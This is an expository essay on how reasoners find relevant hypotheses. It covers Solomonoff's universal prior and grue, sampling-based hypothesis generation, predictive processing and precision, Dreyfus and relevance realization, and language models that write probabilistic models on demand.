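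A hypothesis that someone thinks of only after seeing the data also needs a prior. Pettigrew suggests asking what prior one would have given it at the start, but this is harder than it sounds. "The coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence" gives the data a probability of 1, twice as high as "it alternates" does, and she could have made up a similar hypothesis for any sequence. There are about 10^30 such hypotheses for 100 tosses. If they have to share a prior of one in a thousand, and "it alternates" has that same prior by itself, alternation ends up far more probable. But this answer depends on her treating the made-up hypothesis as one of a huge family and alternation as special, and she decides this when she already knows how the coin landed. To avoid any suspicion of favouring whatever happened to fit, she would have needed a prior for every hypothesis before the first toss.

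## Priors over every hypothesis, and the search they require

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a way to give every possible hypothesis a prior. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program and gave shorter programs more weight. If this works, nobody has to decide in advance which hypotheses are worth considering, because none are left out.

### Weighing programs

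Some long things have short descriptions. A program can print one thousand 9s with a single repeated instruction, but to print a random thousand-digit number, it has to contain practically all the digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a hypothesis h the probability

P(h) = 2^-K(h)

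so each extra bit halves the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and no computable hypothesis has a prior of zero. William of Occam advised preferring the simplest, and simple hypotheses start with the most weight.

Coin tosses help explain the formula. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular 20-bit program is 2^-20, or about one in a million. The universal probability of some data is, in effect, the chance that a program written this way produces output beginning with those data.

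Here is how it applies to the coin that alternated for 100 tosses. The program lengths are invented.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Prior | Probability of the 100 tosses | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 10 | 2^-10 | 2^-100 | 2^-110 |
| It alternates, starting with heads | 20 | 2^-20 | 1 | 2^-20 |
| It was bound to give exactly these 100 results | 110 | 2^-110 | 1 | 2^-110 |

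Alternation starts out about a thousand times less probable than a fair coin. The two are equally probable after 10 tosses, and after 100 alternation is more probable by a factor of 2^90, or about 10^27. The made-up hypothesis that lists all the results fits just as well, but including the list lowers its prior so much that it ends up no more probable than the fair coin. The woman watching the coin doesn't have to decide, after seeing the tosses, that alternation is special.

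The prior also limits how often she can be wrong. Write p_t for the probability she gives to the actual result of toss t just before it happens. Multiplying these together gives the probability that she originally gave to the whole sequence. That is at least 2^-K, the prior of the true program, because the true program was certain to produce the sequence. Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, it follows that

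Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ K × ln 2

For a 20-bit program, the right-hand side is about 13.9, so she can give the actual result a probability below one half on at most 27 tosses, even if the coin keeps alternating forever. A similar bound holds when the true process is partly random, as with a biased coin.

### New theories and old knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter say that the universal prior formally solves the problem of new theories. Every reasonable hypothesis is already in the space, so none is ever really new. If a scientist thinks of one late, she gives it the prior 2^-K that it should have had all along and updates on all the old evidence. She needn't worry that she designed the theory to fit that evidence, because a theory that fits only because the data are built into it needs a long program and so has a tiny prior. Their example is the ancient model of the planets, which had to add circles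 upon circles to match the observations until Copernicus proposed a more elegant model.

This answer is better than reverse Bayesianism's because it specifies how much probability a new theory should get. But a scientist must have the theory before she can assign it that probability. Nineteenth-century physicists could not have used this method to find relativity without searching through the programs.

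The theory treats background knowledge as data y that a program can use, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x with access to y. K(x|y) is about the same as K(x) if y contains nothing useful, and much smaller if y contains most of x. Suppose a screen repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound on total error is proportional to a million. After one showing, the program only has to copy what it has already received, so the bound on future errors is very small.

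One could therefore measure the relevance of y to x by how much y shortens the program for x. This measure would cover any kind of knowledge, including connections that nobody has drawn as an arrow. But Rathmanner and Hutter concede that Solomonoff's method does not explicitly account for relevant background knowledge, and that it can be hard to know in advance what is relevant to an experiment. This doesn't matter for an ideal reasoner, which can put everything it has observed since birth in front of the new data and predict how the whole sequence continues, but Dennett's robot could not do that with a bomb in the room.

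### No computer can finish

A much faster computer wouldn't help the robot, because the universal prior is uncomputable. To find K for a string, we would have to run every program shorter than the shortest one known to produce it, and see whether any of them produces it too. Some of those programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. A program that has printed nothing for a year might still print the string tomorrow. We can raise our lower bound on a universal probability by running more programs for longer, but we never know how close the bound is to the true value.

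There are computable substitutes. One, due to Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 20-bit program that takes a billion steps counts as about 50 bits. Another, context tree weighting, uses only rules that predict the next result from the last few. With a memory of six results there are about 210 billion such rules for a coin, yet the method averages over all of them quickly and exactly, which shows that considering billions of hypotheses need not take billions of steps. It would soon learn that a coin alternates, or that it lands in pairs. But it would never fully learn a coin that lands heads only on prime-numbered tosses, since no fixed number of recent results is enough to predict it. The method is fast because its designers left out most hypotheses, so its model can be misspecified like any other.

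A reasoner can't have both a prior that covers every computable process and predictions that it can compute. For any prediction method that a computer can run, somebody could build a machine that runs the same method and always produces the result to which the method assigns the lower probability. The method would be wrong every time, even though the machine is itself a computable process. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because no machine can compute its predictions.

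The theory also assumes that the world follows a computable process, though this is a smaller worry. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the known laws of physics can run on a computer with a source of random bits. They also prove that if any computable method predicts an uncomputable world well, the universal predictor eventually will too.

### Green, grue and fridgeons

The length of a program depends on the language. "It alternates" might take 20 bits in one language and far more in another, and someone could design a language in which any one chosen string, however complicated, takes a single bit.

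The standard reply is that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant. If an interpreter for language A takes c bits to write in language B, then anything we can describe in A takes at most c more bits to describe in B. This c is the same for every hypothesis, so with enough data it stops mattering.

The amount of data needed can be large, though. An interpreter of 1,000 bits is only as long as 125 characters of ordinary text, but it allows priors to differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. If "it alternates" took 1,020 bits instead of 20 and "the coin is fair" still took 10, the woman would need 1,010 tosses instead of 10 before the two hypotheses were equally probable.

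More data do not help us choose between some pairs of hypotheses. In 1954, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to green things before some future time t and to blue things afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Why then should we expect emeralds to stay green rather than grue?

In our language, "all emeralds are grue" is the longer hypothesis, since it has to mention t and two colours. If that takes 30 extra bits, the prior favours "all emeralds are green" by about a billion to one. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t and green afterwards) would need the extra bits to define green, as "grue until t and then bleen", so his odds would be reversed. Until t, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the likelihoods cancel and the odds don't change. When t arrives, the grue speaker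 will see his mistake and recover. The theorem limits the total number of such mistakes, but it doesn't help him decide what to expect tomorrow.

A trace of this appears even in the universal prior's ordinary predictions. The prior gives a slightly higher probability that the next raven will be a different colour after a million black ravens than after 982,093, because "black until the millionth" is a shorter description than "black until the 982,093rd". Both probabilities are negligible, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend the difference as justified caution about simple numbers.

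Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude a grue language as unnatural because it has an arbitrary bias built in. Most people would agree, but Rathmanner and Hutter admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural language for this purpose. They suggest testing whether the language has a short interpreter in some agreed reference language, but choosing the most natural reference language would be circular.

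The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares grue with Fodor's fridgeons, the particles that exist while his fridge is on. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching on his fridge changes every particle in the universe, which is a problem for the common sense law of inertia, that most things stay the same. Whether that law holds therefore depends on which words we use to list things, as Goodman's prediction about emeralds does.

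Program length works better for fridgeons than for grue. A program needs only one short line to define a fridgeon, and that line covers every particle, so the change is small when measured by the length of its description rather than by the number of facts. The same approach doesn't work for grue, because the green and grue hypotheses disagree about what will happen.

### What a learner could think and what it does think

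A reasoner can have a huge hypothesis space without storing a list of its members, just as English speakers can use the rules of grammar to form sentences they have never memorised. A few rules for combining simpler parts can define infinitely many hypotheses and give each one a prior that depends on the rules used to build it.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes latent and explicit hypothesis spaces using the example of an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. The latent space is everything someone could type on it, which includes *The Tempest* but not a painting by Vermeer or a poem in Russian. The explicit space is the pages typed so far, and only those can be read, compared or corrected. Thinking of a hypothesis moves it from the latent space to the explicit one.

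She argues that every learner must have a latent space that never grows. If we can explain a process that adds hypotheses to it, that process must follow rules, and those rules already define a larger space that includes the additions. If we can't explain the process, the new hypotheses appear at random, and there is nothing to study. A Russian typewriter would make new documents possible, but then the real latent space is everything one could type on any machine one could build.

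The hypothesis "It alternates" was latent in the sense that it was missing from the woman's calculation, but she would have understood it at once if somebody had mentioned it. A Bayesian can therefore say that she had the right hypothesis space and only failed to search it.

If a prior covers every hypothesis, much depends on how the learner searches them. A page of 2,000 characters can be typed in about 10^3398 ways on a typewriter with 50 keys, and knowing that one of them is a page of *The Tempest* doesn't help anyone write it. Perfors says that a learner finds hypotheses by manipulating the parts from which it builds them. In this example the parts are the keys, and the difficulty is knowing which ones to press.

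### A short walk through the possibilities

When Johannes Kepler was trying to describe the orbits of the planets, he started with circles and considered several other shapes before he tried an ellipse. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, use him as an example of someone who was held up because the right hypothesis had not occurred to him. They propose that people generate hypotheses by a random walk:

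1. Start at a hypothesis that the question mentions. If it mentions none, pick one at random according to the priors.
2. Propose another hypothesis, usually a similar one.
3. If it is more probable than the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. If it is a third as probable, for instance, move one time in three.
4. Repeat, and judge how probable a hypothesis is by the share of the steps spent on it.

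This is a standard statistical method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the third step, the reasoner needs only the prior times the likelihood for each of the two hypotheses she is comparing, so she avoids the slow part of Bayes' rule, which is adding up the total over all hypotheses. The shares approach the correct posteriors if the walk is long enough, but after a short walk they still depend on where it began.

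Suppose our driver's evidence makes a flat battery 60 percent likely, corroded terminals 5 percent and an empty tank 35 percent, so the probability of an electrical fault is 0.65. At each step she considers moving to one of the other two faults, chosen with equal probability. If she starts at the flat battery, she will be at an electrical fault after one step with probability 0.71, because she often rejects the proposed move and stays where she is. If she starts at the corroded terminals, the probability is 0.50, because both alternatives are more probable, so she always moves, and half the time she moves to the empty tank. After two steps the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.64. The starting point soon stops mattering with three hypotheses, but with billions it could affect the result for as long as anyone is willing to keep searching.

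The model therefore implies that mentioning likely examples should raise people's estimates, and mentioning unlikely ones should lower them. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by asking people to imagine a scene in which they could see only one object. When that object was a table, some people estimated the probability that the scene also contained an object starting with C. For others, the question was worded as "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C", or as "a cannon, a cow, a canoe or any other object starting with C". All three versions have the same correct answer.

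| Participants | Conditions | Likely examples | Unlikely examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 seconds per question | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates |
| 180 | Same examples, paired with different visible objects | No clear effect | Lowered estimates |
| 62 | 5 seconds, with a bonus for speed | Raised estimates, more so in fast answers | Lowered estimates, with no clear difference between fast and slow answers |
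| 69 | Had to remember three digits | Raised estimates, about as much as in the first experiment | Lowered estimates more than in the first experiment |

The most informative result is that the examples lowered the estimate. If people had simply added a cow and a canoe to what they had already thought of, the estimate could only have risen. The second experiment also showed that the effect depends on the context. For example, "a cup, a coffee maker" is an unhelpful start for someone imagining a road, as is "a cabin, a crosswalk" for someone imagining a sink.

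The same mechanism could explain why hearing about one newspaper's endorsement made people less willing to bet on the Republicans. The search starts from the endorsement, a weak reason to expect a win, and soon moves to reasons to expect a loss. The mechanism could also explain why people assigned so little probability to "all other problems" in the fault-tree experiment, if their searches rarely got from the listed causes to the missing ones.

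The evidence that people take fewer steps under pressure is weaker. Time pressure and the memory task were each supposed to strengthen both effects, but each clearly strengthened only one. The best-fitting number of steps did fall, from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 with less time and 110 when people had to remember digits. But Dasgupta and colleagues also let the assumed number of hidden objects fall, from six to three to two, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in people's answers is due to taking fewer steps.

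The experiments are also better evidence of where people start than of how they continue. For the scenes, the model proposed each new hypothesis completely at random, without favouring similar ones. The evidence for small steps comes from other experiments. In one by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 10 gave lower estimates. A walk that starts at an irrelevant number and moves away in small steps would produce this.

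A short walk is not guaranteed to give a good answer. Approximate inference is NP-hard in general, as the wedding example showed, so there must be cases in which every quick method fails. A walker can also get stuck. If she rejects every proposal, her hypothesis is better than the ones she has compared it with, but there may be a much better one that she never tries.

### Learning a concept by luck

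Fodor made an argument that seems to rule out some of these searches from the start. To learn the concept "magnetic" by testing hypotheses, he said, a child has to consider a hypothesis about magnetic things. But if she can think about magnetic things, she already has the concept. Perfors calls this true but trivial, because every concept a person could ever have is latent in what the brain can represent, and the child still has to learn to make the concept available for use.

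Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, finds a different flaw, which is Fodor's assumption that anyone who does something must have had the ability to do it. A terrible golfer who hits a hole-in-one off a tree doesn't have the ability to hit holes-in-one, and someone who draws ball 58 from a bag of 10,000 had no ability to draw that ball. Likewise, a child whose random search happens to produce a thought about magnetic things need not have had the ability to think about them.

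His main example uses a 2012 model by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum. A child believes objects come in two kinds: magnets, which attract each other, and everything else, which does nothing. Her mind makes random changes to this theory, following a grammar that allows new terms. One change adds a third kind, objects that magnets attract but that don't attract each other. This fits what she has seen of paper clips better than the old theory did, so she keeps it and uses it again. She now has the concept of this third kind because the evidence supported it.

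Deigan says the search builds hypotheses as it goes, in reply to the objection that they must all be in the child's head already, like the balls in the bag. Someone who can play legal chess, for example, has not stored every legal game. A harder objection is that luck can explain how the child came up with the theory but not how she tested it, which looks like a skill. Deigan compares her to a bad golfer whose lucky shot lands a foot from the hole. The golfer can make the remaining short putt, but he still doesn't have the ability to play the whole hole that well. Deigan accepts that it is an empirical question whether children's thoughts really depend on luck until the evidence confirms them.

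This shows that Fodor's circle can be escaped, but the argument works only if the new thought was unlikely. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing it, the child will need about 10,000 attempts on average. She learns faster if something guides her search toward good ideas, but then it becomes more natural to say that she could think of them all along. A solution to the relevance problem would have to explain that guidance.

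### An ideal that nobody can follow

Because Solomonoff's reasoner needs no guidance, some people doubt that studying it can teach us much about reasoners that do. *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo 2020) criticizes the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal against which we should understand all other reasoning, including that of people and future AI systems. It does not object to Bayesian statistics.

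Ngo compares an ideal Bayesian with Blockhead, an imaginary machine that uses a gigantic table listing the best response to every series of inputs lasting less than a million years. Blockhead would behave perfectly, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works, because it only looks things up. In Ngo's view, an ideal Bayesian isn't thinking either, because it just simulates every possible universe and crosses off the ones that don't match its observations.

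An invented dialogue makes the criticism more specific. Alice wants to be more like an ideal Bayesian and asks whether she should consider as many far-fetched hypotheses as she can, such as being deceived by an evil demon. Bob says that this would waste her time. She asks whether the fact that a strange idea has just popped into her head is evidence for it. Bob tells her to use common sense about when updating is worth the effort. His advice is good each time, but it relies on common sense, which an ideal Bayesian doesn't need because it never has to choose what to think about.

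Several readers replied that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can follow it. One compared it to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine of maximum efficiency. Nobody can build one, and its equations alone won't improve a car, but a good engineer knows about it. Another reader had worked on a large company's spelling checker, whose code was scattered over many files, and realised that it was combining a prior with evidence. This reader then noticed that two exponents differed for no good reason. The exponents had been fitted to data, and the fit looked good only because some test examples were also in the training data. Correcting this improved the checker.

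The spelling checker is a good answer to the claim that the ideal is useless, because someone who already had a system used the ideal to work out where to look for a fault. The ideal would have been less help to someone deciding what a spelling checker should take into account. Chess is similar. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that searching every line of play to the end would give perfect moves, and that Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a much smaller search. The perfect search defines a good move, but Deep Blue's programmers still had to work out which lines to ignore.

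The woman with the coin has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the only step she proposes is to change the probability of heads, she will never reach alternation. If she can also add arrows, alternation is only a step or two away, but a toss might depend on the time of day, the person throwing, the toss seven before it, or many other things. If she picks at random from a thousand such candidates, she will pick the previous toss on average once in a thousand attempts. To find it quickly, she has to favour it before she has any evidence that it matters.

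Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people may learn from experience which hypotheses to propose for which data. This would help with familiar kinds of problem, as the mechanic's habits did. Someone who has spent years watching traffic lights might think of alternation much sooner than someone who has only watched dice, although both would understand the idea as soon as they heard it.

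## Predictive processing and embodied accounts of relevance

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that living creatures, because they have bodies, needs and habits, are always attending to roughly the right things already. Someone who has watched traffic lights for years, for example, does not have to search through a thousand hypotheses to think that they alternate. On this view, the relevance problem arises only for an imaginary reasoner that starts with an unsorted list of facts. One version of the view, predictive processing, is a Bayesian theory of the brain. Other versions appeal to the body and its skills, and some of their defenders claim that no computation could find what is relevant.

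### Correcting a prediction

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses are about to receive and uses the differences between predicted and actual signals, called prediction errors, to correct itself. *Framing the predictive mind* (Reynolds, 2024) traces the theory to research on vision and hearing in the 1990s. Many objects can produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the brain needs expectations to interpret it. With these expectations, the brain can also save effort by concentrating on whatever it failed to predict.

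For example, someone who hears a noise may first guess that it came from the north. The next sounds don't quite fit, so she gradually revises her guess to north-east. She can also reduce the error by acting, perhaps by walking towards the noise to hear it better. Proponents call this active inference, and they explain ordinary actions in the same way. If you want coffee, your brain predicts that you will be drinking some, and your body moves until the prediction comes true.

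How far an error should change the estimate depends on how reliable the signal is. The theory calls this estimated reliability precision and defines it as one divided by the variance, so a signal that varies widely around the truth has low precision. If the errors in both the prediction and the observation follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

new estimate = (prior precision × prediction + signal precision × observation) / (prior precision + signal precision)

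Suppose our driver has finally got her car going. She expects the car ahead to be 10 metres away, with precision 1, but it looks 14 metres away, and her eyesight has precision 3. Her new estimate is

(1 × 10 + 3 × 14) / (1 + 3) = 52 / 4 = 13

The error was 4 metres, and she corrects her estimate by three quarters of it because her eyesight has three quarters of the total precision. In worse conditions the same observation has less effect:

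| Conditions | Precision of her eyesight | New estimate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3 | 13.00 |
| Dusk | 1 | 12.00 |
| Fog | 0.1 | 10.36 |
| Thick fog | 0.01 | 10.04 |

In thick fog she is in effect ignoring what she sees, although nobody has labelled it irrelevant.

In *The many faces of precision*, Clark (2013) argues that the brain uses such weights to reorganise itself for each task. Errors with very low precision have little or no influence on later processing, so changing the weights changes which parts of the brain affect which others. He discusses the example of imagining that you are reaching for a cup. If predicting a movement causes it, it is hard to see how you could imagine the movement while keeping still. The proposed solution is that the brain lowers the precision of signals about the position of your arm, although these signals matter a great deal when you actually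 reach. You can then work out what would happen if you reached for the cup, without your arm moving.

Clark cites a brain-imaging study in which unexpected events changed how strongly visual areas influenced motor areas. This is evidence that prediction errors can redirect the flow of information, but only between a few areas in a simple task. It doesn't show that the brain can find one useful fact in a lifetime's knowledge this way. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, are more sceptical than Clark. They write that the brain has to cope with uncertainty, but that Bayesian probability is only one of several formal theories of how to do that. They recommend remaining agnostic about whether brains contain things like precision weights.

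### Starting without a list

If precision determines what a creature ignores, the creature may never need to sort through its knowledge. Linson, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception*, treat an animal's entire body as a model of the environment it evolved in. A bacterium inherits responses that suit its surroundings. A person visiting a university for the first time has already learned to expect lecture halls and a café, so when she is hungry she looks for the café. Neither has to survey all the facts and then work out which of them matter.

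According to Reynolds, Linson and colleagues conclude that the frame problem affects only theories on which the mind takes in information, processes it and then produces an action. In active inference, expectations nested within broader expectations determine what is relevant, and the model's probabilities deal with the logical frame problem.

This helps with the tea-making robot. It could lift the cup and expect nothing else to happen, without checking its list of sentences. When the spoon rattled, the error would show which belief needed revising. But errors are useful only if they arrive in time. If Dennett's robot doesn't expect the bomb to come along on the wagon, it may not notice an error until the bomb explodes.

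Supporters of predictive processing differ over how much it achieves. Reynolds quotes a 2019 paper in which Clark says that choosing what to do next, given a large body of knowledge, is "no more challenging" with the theory's resources than with traditional ones. This is much weaker than claiming that the problem has dissolved. Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and John Vervaeke made a stronger claim in 2022, which Reynolds interprets as saying that relevance simply is precision. According to the introduction to *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, their account holds that we can ignore things intelligently because of trade-offs in setting precision.

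### Skilled coping

Dreyfus argued that programs face a regress of contexts, and he thought that people avoid it by relying on skills rather than on stored facts and rules. Reynolds gives the example of a man mending a fence with a hammer. The nails matter to him because of what he is doing, and he doesn't find them by reviewing everything in the garden. If the dog barks for its food or the washing machine finishes, he can switch to that instead. In Dreyfus's terms, the situation "solicits" an action from him.

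The body has two roles in this account. It gives each creature a "here" and a "now", so an animal can treat a nearby predator as more of a threat than one across a river without reasoning about distances. It also limits what the creature can do, and therefore what it needs to consider. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, and Dreyfus asked how we could learn anything by trial and error if every similarity counted. He appealed to the body to explain why only some do.

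Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also studied how people acquire skills. Beginners often follow explicit rules, whereas experts see what the situation calls for. Chess masters kept most of their skill when they had to move very quickly while also doing another task, such as counting. This is good evidence that experts don't need to reason through their moves consciously, but it isn't evidence that their brains calculate nothing. A defender of predictive processing could say that years of practice had improved the masters' expectations. Dreyfus describes very well what a theory of relevance has to explain but, as Reynolds acknowledges, he gave no detailed account of how brains and bodies produce such skills.

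### Who sets the precision?

Reynolds uses Dreyfus's account to argue that predictive processing has not solved the problem either. He is challenging the claim that the theory can explain all of cognition by itself. One defence he considers is that relevance just is precision, and he asks whether this explains relevance or merely renames it. The driver should trust her eyes less in fog, but her brain has to work out that the fog matters here, rather than the time of day or the song on the radio. *Consciousness in active inference* describes precision as "something that itself has to be inferred". If the brain needs to know the context to set precisions, and needs precisions to identify the context, we still have to explain how it works out what is relevant. Reynolds fears that precision has become a "magic modulator". When a kangaroo jumps into the road, we can say that the driver's brain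 gives it high precision, but this only redescribes her noticing it.

Precision also seems to be the wrong quantity. *Memory formation as selection* distinguishes a signal's reliability from its significance to the system that receives it. A dashboard clock is extremely reliable but has no bearing on whether a driver should brake. A vague shape in the fog is unreliable, but if there is a 2 percent chance that it is a child, it matters more than anything else she can see. Active inference can handle this case because the driver's model includes a strong preference for not hitting anyone, so she slows down and looks again. But then the shape's relevance depends on its possible causes and her preferences as well as on precision.

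One reply to the regress is that the brain learns its precisions. Suppose a higher level of the brain keeps track of whether there is fog, and a lower level estimates distances. If the driver's estimates in fog have typically been wrong by about 3.2 metres, their variance is about 10 and their precision about 0.1. She can learn this from her errors without asking which facts are relevant to eyesight. *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain* describes evidence that people find bright or sudden objects hard to ignore, possibly because strong signals have usually been reliable in the past, but can learn to ignore a distracting object when it follows a predictable pattern. The evidence comes from tasks that give people many chances to learn the pattern, so it provides little information about new situations.

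There must also be a highest level, with nothing above it to set its precisions. The usual answer is that evolution set them, since animals whose expectations didn't suit their surroundings left fewer descendants. Reynolds objects that listing an animal's inherited expectations would be an enormous task, and that species sometimes change their habits quickly. The first point is a difficulty for scientists rather than for the animal, which only has to have the expectations. His stronger objection is that there are so many ways to stay alive that the need to survive doesn't determine whether a hungry animal should search for food, hide or sleep, let alone where it should search.

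These replies stop the regress, because a chain of learned expectations can end in inherited ones. But evolution and learning then determine much of what counts as relevant, and precision weighting relies on an arrangement it doesn't explain. Reynolds cites a 2022 paper by Julian Kiverstein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to active inference but accept that in most of its models somebody has specified the possibilities in advance.

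A deeper problem, according to Reynolds, is that weighing hypotheses is different from coming up with them. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and realises that a snake could have come through it. Some defenders of predictive processing treat this as Bayesian selection among models, but Holmes has to think of the snake hypothesis before he can select it. A predictive brain could generate hypotheses by a random walk, as Dasgupta and colleagues propose, but it would still need some guidance about where to look.

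Reynolds is less convincing when he argues from the limits of robots built on predictive processing. Their shortcomings may be due to poor engineering, and a theory can be true of brains even if nobody has built a successful robot based on it. He also allows that large language models arguably pass the Turing test. Because these models have no bodies, this is awkward for Dreyfus's emphasis on the body.

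In *What active inference still can't do*, Parvizi-Wayne (2025) examines both a newer account that claims to solve the relevance problem with active inference and earlier attempts to solve it. He finds them all inadequate as explanations and adds that no other framework in cognitive science has succeeded either.

### Relevance realization

Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, calls the ability to find what matters relevance realization. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, compares relevance with biological fitness. Thick fur makes an animal fitter in the Arctic but not in the desert. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere, but biologists can still explain how natural selection produces fitness. In the same way, a theory of relevance should describe the process that finds relevant things rather than what they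 have in common.

Vervaeke proposes opponent processing, in which a creature sets competing strategies against each other and shifts the balance between them according to the results. The most general trade-off is between efficiency and resilience. Others are between exploiting what one knows and exploring, between specialised and general methods, and between focusing on one thing and spreading one's attention. When her car wouldn't start, the driver could have kept testing the battery or looked for some other fault. If she learned nothing new from further tests, the balance should have shifted towards looking elsewhere.

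Predictive processing offers a way to implement this. A creature can track how quickly its prediction errors are falling and favour activities in which they fall fast. It then only needs to notice whether it is making progress, not calculate the value of every alternative. This resembles Sperber and Wilson's suggestion that the mind drops unproductive lines of thought, and it is a plausible account of when to change strategy. But as Reynolds points out, it leaves open which of the many options to change to. A driver who decides to explore still has to choose between the terminals, the fuel and many other things.

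Riedl (2022), in *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, places this problem at the centre of rationality. In Savage's terms, a person has to turn the large world into a small one before she can calculate the best decision. Jaeger and colleagues argue that predictive processing doesn't explain this step, because it takes the creature's goals for granted. A brain can give a signal more weight only in relation to some goal, so they want to first explain how a creature comes to have goals.

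Enactive theorists trace relevance to organisms' need to keep producing themselves. A cell uses enzymes to make its components, including more enzymes, and it dies if this stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whereas a program gets its purpose from whoever wrote it. Not all enactive theorists think predictive processing fits their view. In *Laying down a forking path*, for example, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) see tensions between the enactive approach and the free energy principle, the mathematical idea behind active inference.

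### Is finding relevance a computation?

Jaeger and colleagues go further and claim that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. Their central argument is roughly this:

1. An algorithm works only within a frame, meaning a set of symbols, operations and possibilities that somebody has defined.
2. Organisms live in a large world. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the ones that do matter have no property in common.
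3. So an organism has to turn its situation into a well-defined problem before it can apply an algorithm.
4. If it used another algorithm to do this, that algorithm would need a frame too, and so on for ever.
5. Organisms do find what is relevant.
6. Therefore they don't do it by means of an algorithm alone.

The second premise is less damaging to algorithms than it looks, because a single rule can identify relevant facts that have nothing in common. In a Bayesian network, the fuel gauge is irrelevant to the battery before the car fails to start and relevant afterwards, and the same test of the network's arrows gives both results. A program also doesn't need a list of everything it might consider, since a few rules can define an infinite hypothesis space. Jaeger and colleagues could correctly reply that any such rules still limit what the program can represent, but they would also have to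 show that people have no such limits.

Because of the regress in the fourth premise, an organism can't choose every frame by using an earlier one. But it may not have chosen its first frame. Their own example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar by adjusting how often it changes the motion of its flagella. It doesn't intend anything, and it inherited the habit from ancestors that survived. They call this basic relevance realization, yet a short program could follow the same rule. If inheritance can stop the regress for a bacterium, design or training might stop it for a machine.

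They would object that the program has nothing at stake. This may be a good reason to deny that anything matters *to* the program, but it doesn't show that the program can't find what matters to a task. A tea-making robot that remembered the spoon would have solved its part of the relevance problem even if the tea didn't matter to it.

A second argument comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that algorithmic models can never completely capture a system organized like an organism. The processes that make an organism's parts depend on one another, so none could exist without the rest. Jaeger and colleagues compare Rosen's claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic cannot prove some truths. They add that evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have specified beforehand.

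Even if Rosen was right, a machine might find relevant facts as well as people do without completely reproducing a living cell, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can simulate parts of the process. Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove, but they don't show that people can do something no program can. Unpredictability doesn't show that a process is beyond computation either, because programs can be unpredictable too. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will run for ever.

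Relevance realization might not *be* a computation even if a computer could do it, just as a planet doesn't calculate its orbit even though a computer can do so very accurately. Jaeger and colleagues give serious reasons to doubt that organisms are computers. They also show why a programmer can't prepare a machine for every situation by writing out the relevant facts in advance. Neither point establishes that a machine can't find what is relevant.

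A review of their paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that they consider only classical computation and leave out unconventional information processing. It explores whether a broader idea of computation could solve the relevance problem. That may be worth pursuing, but the reviewer concedes too much by looking for an unusual kind of computer, because the paper's argument hasn't ruled out the ordinary kind.

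## Language models that build probabilistic models on demand

Jaeger and colleagues argued that an organism has to turn its situation into a well-defined problem before it can apply an algorithm. Some cognitive scientists now attempt this step with a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. The language model reads a question and writes a small probabilistic model of whatever seems relevant to the question. An ordinary Bayesian method then calculates the answer from that model.

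Brooke-Wilson, who questioned Fodor's explanation of why perception is quick, developed the idea as a theory of how people think in his 2023 doctoral dissertation. He calls a mind or machine that works this way a model synthesis architecture. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins, Brooke-Wilson and colleagues built a working version and compared its answers with people's.

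### A small model for each question

Write T for the task, K for everything the reasoner knows and A for an answer. An ideal Bayesian would calculate P(A | T, K). That can take far too long, and most of K usually has no bearing on the question anyway. Wong and colleagues propose that a person instead picks out a small part of her knowledge, K′, and builds a model M from it, so that

P(A | M) ≈ P(A | T, K′) ≈ P(A | T, K)

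Either approximation can fail. She may leave out a fact that matters, or she may recall the right facts and put them together badly.

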